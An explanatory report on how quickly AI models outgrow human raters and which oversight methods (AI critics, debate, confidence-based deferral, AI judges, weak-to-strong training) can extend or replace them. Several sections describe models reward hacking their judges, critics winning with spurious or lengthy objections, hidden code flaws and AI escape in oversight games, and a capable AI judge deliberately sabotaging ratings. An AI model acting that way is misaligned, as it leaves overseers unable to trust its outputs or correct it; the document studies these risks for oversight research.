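Naam's comparison is indirect, because he estimated the METR horizons from a general index of model ability. Some of the gap may also come from the human times, since a newcomer can take far longer over a task than the employee who normally does it. But the direction of the gap is plausible. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result, as raters usually do, instead of running an automatic check. A developer should therefore measure the horizon on a sample of its own tasks, and use METR's only until it has done so.

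### What can break the estimate

Progress is uneven even within one kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold increase in horizon takes about a year. A pool of raters that reviews code, documentation and interface designs therefore needs a separate estimate for each, since an average could be wrong for all three.

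The cost of checking may not grow in step with the length of the task. Let *g* describe how it grows, so that doubling the task length multiplies checking time by 2^g. The formula then becomes:

time left = (doubling time / g) × log₂(time available / time needed now)

In the example, raters have 30 minutes for a check that takes six. If *g* is 1, they remain useful for 8.4 months, as before. If checking time grows only with the square root of task length, *g* is 0.5 and they remain useful for nearly 17 months. If it grows with the square of task length, because every part of a program can interact with every other part, *g* is 2 and they remain useful for about four months.

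Raters sometimes lack knowledge rather than time. McAleese and colleagues' code reviewers sometimes missed bugs because they didn't know the software library. If more time doesn't improve raters' accuracy, the formula doesn't apply, and the developer has to look for different knowledge rather than give raters more hours.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that raises its pool's limit from three minutes to 30 can expect to gain much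 less extra time than the formula predicts.

Long tasks are also hard to measure. When METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, horizons would take 13 months to grow from the low end of that range to the high end. The task set had too few long tasks, and for 29% of all its tasks METR had to rely on an expert's estimate of how long a human would take. As models failed fewer of the tasks, the results also became more sensitive to the method of analysis. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, though this is only a little more than a month of progress.

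METR's November update added longer tasks, but a developer would have the same difficulty testing raters on them. Timing one person per task on 330 tasks of 27 hours each would take about 8,900 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

Some tasks have no automatic score, however short or long they are. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two from the November update. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second result bears directly on raters because it compares people and models as judges. Models had not yet overtaken people at judging on that task, even though the same models could do more than a day's programming.

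Finally, AI may speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

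If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the time left in the example would fall from 8.4 months to 4.2. METR's published horizons show no such change so far. Their doubling time was 89 or 109 days in January, depending on the task set, and about 110 days in November. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A laboratory whose raters judge its unreleased models should therefore plan for the faster rate, while a company that adapts public models can start from 3.6 months.

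Gradual acceleration matters most for raters who seem safe. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, raters with 2.3 doublings left lose only about two weeks, but raters with ten doublings left have 23 months instead of 36.

### When to retest and what to do about the result

Forecasts of model progress go out of date too quickly to replace tests. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and knows its measurements as well as almost anyone, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Two months later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November, METR's figure was 27 hours, close to her original prediction, though it was measured on different tasks.

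For software, a full test about once per doubling, or every three to four months, is reasonable. In the example, raters near their limit lose about eight points of accuracy in that time. A test with 330 pairs can reliably detect a drop of ten points, so if tests of that size were more frequent, the changes between them would mostly be due to chance. A major new model justifies testing early. In a slower-moving field, the interval can be longer, but it should leave time for at least two more tests before the estimated date.

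The developer can spread the work by mixing 25 known-answer pairs a week into the raters' normal tasks. That makes about 325 pairs a quarter, which take around 160 hours at half an hour each. This is about 3% of the work of a pool that produces 10,000 labels a quarter, but more than half the work of a pool that produces 600. That pool might have to use a smaller test that detects only a collapse in accuracy.

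| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is clearly below 50% on one type of flaw | Stop training on the affected labels immediately |
| Accuracy on the new model's pairs falls to about 60%, but holds steady on an older model's | Try more time and context, then assistance or more skilled raters |
| An AI judge is as accurate as the raters on the same pairs | Test whether adding the raters' labels still improves on the judge alone |
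| The estimated time left is shorter than the time needed to replace the raters, plus a margin for error | Start preparing the replacement |

The 60% threshold reflects the cost of the extra labels, so a developer who gets labels very cheaply could set it lower. The 50% threshold should stay fixed, because labels that are less than 50% accurate do harm. A measured accuracy of 40% on 190 pairs is too low to be explained by random guessing.

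The last of these triggers will often occur first. If recruiting and training specialists takes four months, and uncertainty about the horizon alone could make the estimate wrong by another four, the developer should start when eight months remain. The raters in the example have 8.4 months left, so the search for their replacements should begin within two weeks, even though the current raters are still right 92% of the time.

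## Helping raters judge work they could not judge alone

A developer whose raters are near their limit can try to raise that limit before replacing them. Scalable oversight methods aim to do this by helping people supervise work they could not judge well alone, usually with help from AI. In the software example, an assistant that let raters check tasks four times as long would keep them useful for two more doublings, or about seven months. An assistant that improved as fast as the model would keep them useful indefinitely. In experiments, assistance has raised raters' limit by a fixed amount in some settings and has not helped in others.

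### How the methods should raise a rater's limit

Suppose a model prepares a tax return for a small company. The rater knows some bookkeeping but is not an accountant, and has to decide whether the return is right.

The rater could break the task into parts, checking one entry at a time against its invoice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a training method based on this idea that combines answers to easy subquestions into a training signal for a hard one. But small mistakes add up. A rater who judges each of 20 entries correctly 95% of the time gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. Some parts, such as deciding whether the owner's van counts as a business expense, may also be nearly as hard as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting a task helps only if people can judge the parts more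 easily than the whole. Whether that holds for the hardest questions in AI safety research is still unknown.

An AI critic reads the tax return and lists possible errors, such as a deduction that appears twice. Checking a specific complaint is usually easier than searching for an unknown error. The rater still has to recognise false complaints and gets no help with errors the critic misses.

Recursive reward modelling repeats this process on progressively harder work. Raters train a critic on simple returns that they can judge themselves, then use it to judge more complicated ones, and their new labels train a better critic. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result as a chain in which each reward model helps train a more capable system. A mistake that both the raters and the critic miss can pass down the chain.

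In a debate, one model argues that the return is right, another argues that it is wrong, and the rater decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which in most experiments is wrong half the time.

These methods are hard to test because researchers want them for work that nobody can check. The usual solution is to recruit people who know less than the model and compare their verdicts with those of experts who know more. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the assistant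 did by itself.

### Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure

The most thorough experiment on helping raters comes from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had members of the public and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers also judged each sentence to provide the reference answers. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes the public raters as weaker at this task than the AI, and the AI as weaker than the trained fact-checkers.

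The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the majority verdict. They treated the share of attempts that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. When that confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. For the rest, they used a majority vote of human raters.

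| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Single raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters judging its low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with raters who saw its evidence judging those cases | 91.3% |

The AI had therefore passed the judging crossover, but the raters had not reached the point of no added value. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, while the raters' majority was right on 71.3%. This 10.8-point difference on about 15% of the sentences accounts for the whole rise from 87.7% to 89.3%.

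To find out what kind of help raters needed on these sentences, Jain and colleagues gave separate groups different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the average accuracy of single raters. The paper's text doesn't give the 45% figure, but the other figures in that row imply it.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
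| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts tended to follow them, which helped by about 15 points when the AI was right and hurt by about 16 when it was wrong. The quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see only the page have to draw their own conclusion, but they can skip that step if they are given a fluent explanation and a verdict.

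Sending only the uncertain cases to people made this worse. The AI was wrong on about one sentence in eight overall, but on four in ten of the sentences raters saw. An assistant that looks helpful across a whole dataset may therefore mislead people on the cases they receive. Several on-screen warnings didn't prevent this, and neither did a bonus that doubled raters' hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time.

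Raters who read a short debate, with one full argument for each verdict, were 64.9% accurate, no better than working alone. They had at least twice as much text to read as in any other version, and may have ignored it. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue both sides.

### Why the benefit faded

In a later round, single raters from the same pool, working alone, were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. When raters judged the AI's low-confidence cases, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the quotations. On those cases, raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than raters without help, who were right 74.1% of the time.

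Practised raters had probably learned to find the evidence themselves, so the quotations added little, but the verdicts could still mislead them. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% result, because those raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the group behind the 89.3% result was new. A developer could therefore get much of the same gain by training raters. Assistance also made every judgment slower.

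Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so a new set of sentences might show a smaller gain. Their method also depends on the AI's confidence being low where it is likely to be wrong. The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were on the low-confidence sentences. People never saw the other 125, which made up roughly three-quarters of the mistakes left in the 91.3% result.

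*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of accepting AI verdicts when confidence is high, warns against letting an automated judge alone settle consequential decisions, because it is sometimes confident and wrong. A developer should therefore also send raters a random sample of the cases where the judge is confident. If raters find many mistakes in one kind of case, people should judge all cases of that kind.

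### Teams that do worse than their better member

Most attempts to combine people and AI have gone less well than this one. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

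MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed more promise in creative work. They also did better where people alone outperformed the AI. Choosing between two answers is a decision, and developers usually seek help for raters because AI has caught up with them, so the average result is a bad sign for assisted labelling.

To beat a stronger AI, a person has to override it mostly when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a rater corrects five of its ten mistakes but also overturns eight of its right answers. Together they get 87 right. If the rater saw only the 20 cases where the AI was least sure, and these included eight of its mistakes, the rater could overturn at most 12 right answers. This is why Jain and colleagues divided the cases before giving people help.

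People and AI can also judge separately and pool their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and AI models made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. Pooling loses this advantage if doctors see the AI's diagnosis first and copy it. A developer who plans to combine human and AI labels should therefore collect at least some of the human labels before raters see any AI verdict.

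### What AI critics added

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early attempt to assist raters in real RLHF labelling. To train it, contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing at least one flaw that a good critique should mention. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors.

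The critic also affected how people judged other work, including ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. Contractors who read its critiques of these answers agreed 24% of the time that there was a serious problem. Without critiques, a second contractor marked such answers down that severely only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may be persuasion, because contractors had no answer key for these tasks and the critiques sometimes pointed to faults that weren't there.

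A critic that flags more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones. Contractors who worked with the critic mainly removed its false reports, so they would add little on this task if a better critic stopped making them.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted labels. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If every rater uses the same critic, its mistakes may appear in all their labels. They also describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and do not know when a second step would be worthwhile.

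### Debate with human judges

Experiments on debate have produced conflicting results, partly because their judges lacked different things. The table gives the judges' accuracy before they heard any arguments, after they heard a single adviser, and after a debate. Where two groups started with different accuracy, the first column shows the debate group's.

| Study and judges | Before | Single adviser | Debate |
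|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, people judging human debaters | – | 74% | 84% |
| 2023, people judging AI debaters | – | 80% | 78% |
| 2025, people judging COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| 2026, people judging little-known technologies | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 on the same topics | 85.3% | 76.6% | 78.9% |
| 2026, GPT-5.2 on the same topics | 84.9% | – | 90.4% |

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) answered questions about a story they had not read, while the debaters had the full text. Human debaters helped by quoting relevant passages and challenging each other. AI debaters quoted less than half as much, relative to the length of their arguments, and often repeated themselves. AI advisers were also less convincing than human ones when they argued for a wrong answer, so an opponent had less to expose.

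A judge who can't see a text gains something just from reading the debaters' quotations from it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser argued for a random answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results on other tasks were mixed. A rater with three minutes to check a long contract might therefore gain a lot from a debate that points to the relevant clause, while someone who has read a whole proof and can't follow it may gain less.

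One-sided advice can be worse than none. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 as judges. When a judge was right at first and a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge stayed right only 49.3% of the time. Raters who read a single model's defence of its own answer are in a similar position. Debate protected the judges with mainstream views in particular. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser (consultancy).

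The largest recent study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It had 507 human participants across five experiments, on subjects such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their subject. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

Debate helped these judges abandon false beliefs, raising their accuracy by 16 points to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. But judges who started below 50% could have improved just by guessing at random, and with about a hundred people per experiment, 57.6% isn't clearly above chance. They were still not good raters, since by the sample-size rule a developer would need about 11 times as many labels at this accuracy as at 75%.

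Voting after the debate worked better. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, while further discussion between judges added nothing. Individual judgments were right 61.3% of the time overall, but the most confident 28% were right 75.0% of the time. Keeping only those means collecting about 3.6 labels for each one used, slightly fewer than the roughly five labels at 61.3% accuracy that provide the same information.

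Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation can sway human judges whether or not a debater is right.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though the decline could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation for the difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and criticised it, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was right.

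Criticism helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions on pairs with known answers before paying for critiques. This involves comparing the critic's accuracy with the raters', then inserting some false objections and counting how many the raters accept.

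Where criticism helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is more useful than rejecting fewer right answers would be, because wrong approvals do the most damage in training. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Extra rounds might still matter during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues had measured the same over-optimisation with reward models. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.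 The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training on the true answers.

In early runs, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, accuracy improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments show that criticism can protect a weak AI judge during training, but not that it would protect human raters.

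### How large a gap help can bridge

If models keep improving and raters don't, the gap between them grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the size of such a gap affects oversight by having AI models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. The team gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then plotted both against its Chatbot Arena rating, a measure of general ability.

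They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise linearly with its general ability, then level off once it played about as well as possible. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. In the oversight games, if skill at overseeing rises faster with general ability than skill at evading oversight, supervision gets easier as both sides improve.

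In debate, judges improved as general ability rose but debaters hardly did, so better judges did not face much more persuasive debaters. In a game about hidden flaws in code, the opponents improved faster than the overseers. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working hidden flaw, though their working flaws were no harder to spot.

The team then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 Elo points more capable than the overseer. A gap that size means users would prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time, by the Elo formula.

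| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while an overseer who guesses in the other games almost never wins. So none of the four methods gives reliable labels at this gap.

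These estimates already include the option of bridging the gap in steps, where a trusted model supervises a slightly more capable one, which then supervises the next. Suppose an overseer wins half its games against an opponent 400 points more capable, and skill in both roles rises one for one with general ability. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer at each step wins 76% of the time, and both steps succeed 58% of the time. Three steps do slightly worse, at 56%, because every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues found that dividing the gap doesn't help when the game favours the opponent at equal ability.

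The calculation treats each step as independent, but a model that has escaped correction at one step may be a bad overseer at the next. The games are also simpler than real work, and the models acted deceptively only because they were instructed to. The percentages are therefore better read as a warning about large gaps than as forecasts. A person can be the first overseer in such a chain, but after that, judging each stronger model depends on AI.

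### A delay or a lasting role

Help that raises the limit of what raters can judge only once will just delay the point at which their data stops adding value. To keep the data useful, the help must improve as the model does. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate has a good chance of doing this because the model being trained also acts as the critic. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research showing that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but also become better critics.

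With human raters, a stronger critic may make one of the study's two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. The critic is more likely to know more than the rater, but its objections may be harder for the rater to check. If a critic objects to step 40 of a proof and the rater can't follow either side, the rater has to trust one of them. Breaking the objection into smaller claims could help if someone without the critic's knowledge can judge each one.

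A good assistant also makes a good AI judge, so the same progress that helps the rater reduces the need for one. With the method of Jain and colleagues, the gain from adding people is:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

In the best result, people judged 14.6% of the cases and were 24 points more accurate than the AI on them, which raised overall accuracy by 3.5 points. At six ratings per case, each extra correct verdict took about 25 ratings. If a better AI were unsure of only 3% of cases and people beat it by 10 points on those, overall accuracy would rise by 0.3 points, and each extra correct verdict would take 60 ratings. Raters might then add too little to be worth keeping, as happened with the hand-written rules in Stockfish.

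In 2026, researchers who had worked on combining human and AI judgment at Google DeepMind left to found Sampura Research, a non-profit with $11 million in initial funding. They expect people to have strengths that complement AI's for many years, and think the field underuses those strengths, partly because AI judges are cheaper and faster to experiment with. Sampura's first project is to build better judges that combine people and AI, and to compare these judges on a public leaderboard.

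One reason to expect human strengths to last is that, as Jain and colleagues point out, AI can be better than people at a task overall and still fail unexpectedly on some cases. A model that has learned to fool an AI judge may not fool a person, whose weaknesses are different. An amateur beat the Go program KataGo by using a weakness that another program had found, which shows that such differences can persist despite a large gap in skill, though this advantage may shrink each year.

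Another part is about values, since an AI can only predict what people want. Critics reply that a committee would not need to meet if an AI could predict its verdict accurately. They also doubt that better conditions can make people's stated values consistent. The researchers answer that someone still has to check the predictions, and that values change. This is a reason to keep asking people what they want, but not to keep asking them whether a program works.

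The remaining argument for using human raters is that a capable AI judge might deliberately sabotage the ratings. This risk can give a developer a reason to use people who are less accurate than the AI on average, as long as their mistakes are independent of the AI's. Those people would audit a sample of cases instead of labeling in bulk, and they would need enough time and evidence to reach a verdict without relying on the AI they were auditing.

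## Choosing what to train on once raters have been overtaken

A developer whose raters can no longer judge the model's answers needs another training signal. Which signal to use depends on whether a computer can check the answer, and on whether the aim is a correct answer or one that people want. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to get a deposit back. A program can check that the letter is under 200 words, someone who knows the law can check that it cites the right rule, and only the tenant can say how friendly it should sound.

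| | The aim is a correct answer | The aim is what people want |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can check it | Tests, proofs and known answers | Programs that check stated wishes, such as a word limit |
| A computer can't check it | Experts' grading criteria, AI judges, and weak labels used with care | People's own choices, users' comments, and AI judges following written principles |

### Rewards from tests and proofs

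The simplest replacement for a reward model is a program that marks answers right or wrong. It can run tests on code, verify each step of a proof written in a formal language, or compare a result with a known answer. The language model writes several answers to the same problem, the program scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same score. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts.

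A few checked answers can be enough to improve a model. In one study, training on eight maths problems raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a great deal of mathematics, by 29.7 points on a standard test. Training on 2,048 problems worked about equally well at the same stage. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had less prior training in maths, gained only 10.8 points. Because it was memorising the eight training problems, it came close to its top score on them after 55 steps, while Qwen took 302.

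Wrong answer keys also hurt the less prepared models more. Llama's maths results suffered once half the keys were wrong, as did a larger Qwen model's results on graph puzzles, which are rare in training text. A developer can catch this early by tracking scores on a separate test during training. If the training score reaches its maximum within a few dozen steps and the test score barely moves, the model is memorising. Training Llama on worked reasoning beforehand fixed the problem, but training it on final solutions alone did not.

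Checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. The Llama models often reached right answers through steps that did not support them. Such solutions would be useless in a tutoring product. Lenient software tests similarly reward programs with bugs.

### Written principles and AI feedback

An AI judge can compare answers that no program can check. The developer writes a principle, such as "prefer the answer that acknowledges uncertainty", the judge picks the answer that follows it better, and the developer trains a reward model on these choices. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as constitutional AI, though the first version still used human labels to teach helpfulness.

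*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no human labels. It starts with eight random labels, then goes through new comparisons one at a time, and the model gives each the label that best fits those already in place. The method then fixes contradictions, such as A beating B while B beats A, and mostly keeps changes that make each label easier to predict from the rest.

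On a collection of everyday requests, a model trained on these labels agreed with the majority of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the same model trained on individual crowd workers' labels. The team also trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 this way. It scored about as well overall as a version trained on Anthropic's production labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. However, the scores came from a reward model based on another Claude model, which may judge answers by the same standards as Claude.

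The method fails when people want something the model would not guess. The researchers made pairs of poems and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. A model told only to pick the better poem did no better than chance. One more sentence of instructions could have told the model about this preference, but people often discover what they want only when they see an answer they dislike. The researchers also expect that people will still have to check whether a model interprets a principle as they meant it.

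Getting better at judging correctness doesn't guarantee getting better at predicting taste. The judge that Wang and colleagues trained without human labels improved greatly on RewardBench, but its agreement with people's choices between chatbot replies on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. People disagree with each other about such replies, so the judge may have had little room to improve.

### Grading criteria as a reward

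Developers can also train on grading criteria written by experts, like those in HealthBench Professional, by using the points an AI judge awards as the reward. They can then see which criteria the model keeps failing, which they couldn't learn from a single preference label.

A reward is only as good as the judge that assigns it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges on 5,003 decisions that people had also made about chemistry answers, essays, chatbot replies and other work. One judge was Jev, a cheap classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

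A second judge is a poor safeguard. Sending Jev's least certain verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the uncertainty cut-off with hindsight. More expensive models made the same errors.

Language models did especially poorly on criteria with several levels. On a collection of assistant replies, the three main models matched people's exact ratings between 39% and 55% of the time, while a rule that ignored the replies matched 60.0%. A developer should compare any judge with such a rule before training on the judge's scores.

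The judges also tended to give lower ratings than people did. This does little harm if a judge marks every answer down equally, because training compares answers to the same request. But if the judge is lenient towards one kind of answer, the model will learn to write that kind. Training also does nothing to preserve qualities that the experts left off the list, so a letter could meet every legal criterion and still insult the landlord.

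### When the judge makes the same mistakes as the model

An AI judge without an answer key has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned the same error as the model it is grading, it will mark that error as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' errors are. In its simplest form, the measure is:

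similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. The full version also accounts for how confident they are and whether they choose the same wrong option.

Suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of two-choice questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, and they share seven of every ten mistakes. If the judge approves only the answers it would have given itself, it approves 70% of the model's wrong answers. A judge that is only 80% accurate but errs independently would approve 20%.

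Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

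The problem appears to be worse among more capable models. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation, and the researchers could not establish the cause. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, but Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same overlap in late 2026. Using another company's model as the judge is therefore only a partial remedy. A developer should choose the judge by testing candidates on questions with known answers and counting how many of the model's wrong answers each one approves.

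### What weak labels can still teach

Labels from outmatched raters can still be useful if the model already has a skill and only needs to learn what people are asking for. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small models in place of people. A small model labelled examples, and a much larger student model trained on those labels. A second large model trained on correct labels to show what was possible. The researchers then calculated the share of the gap that the student had closed:

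performance gap recovered = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller)

If the labeller is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always beat their labellers. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for trusting its own confident answers. Preference data was the hardest case, and students trained on weak versions of ChatGPT's preference labels usually recovered only about 10%. When these students were much more capable than their labeller, their accuracy peaked before they had gone through the data once, then fell as they learned to copy the labeller's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 theory paper, similarly concludes that the labeller must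 be fairly accurate and the student must not train for too long.

Burns and colleagues warn that people may be worse teachers than these small models, because a strong model has read so much human writing that it may find human mistakes easier to imitate. But Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from labellers whose errors differed from their own. On questions that the labeller got right and a model trained on correct labels got wrong, students answered 42.2% correctly, so some of them had learned something new from the weak labels. Old human labels may have the same value if people notice things that models miss.

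A reward model can score well on familiar data but poorly on unfamiliar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one preference collection and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as harmlessness. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its own collection, which is possible only when there is almost no gap to recover, and transferred badly to another collection. Penalising students for drifting too far from their original internal representations helped in most cases. On unfamiliar data, it raised one student's lead over its labeller from 0.60 to 4.41 points, but another student trained this way finished 2.61 points behind its labeller.

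In the later paper *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The student was a small open model with 4 billion parameters. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, which could be chance. Developers can't yet rely on these methods to make up for labels from raters the model has overtaken.

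### Correcting examples instead of ranking answers

Unreliable comparisons may be more useful for repairing training examples than for preference optimisation. Ye and colleagues studied models that had learned from example answers written by weak supervisors, and so had copied some of their mistakes. Direct preference optimisation on the same supervisors' comparisons, the usual next step, added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse.

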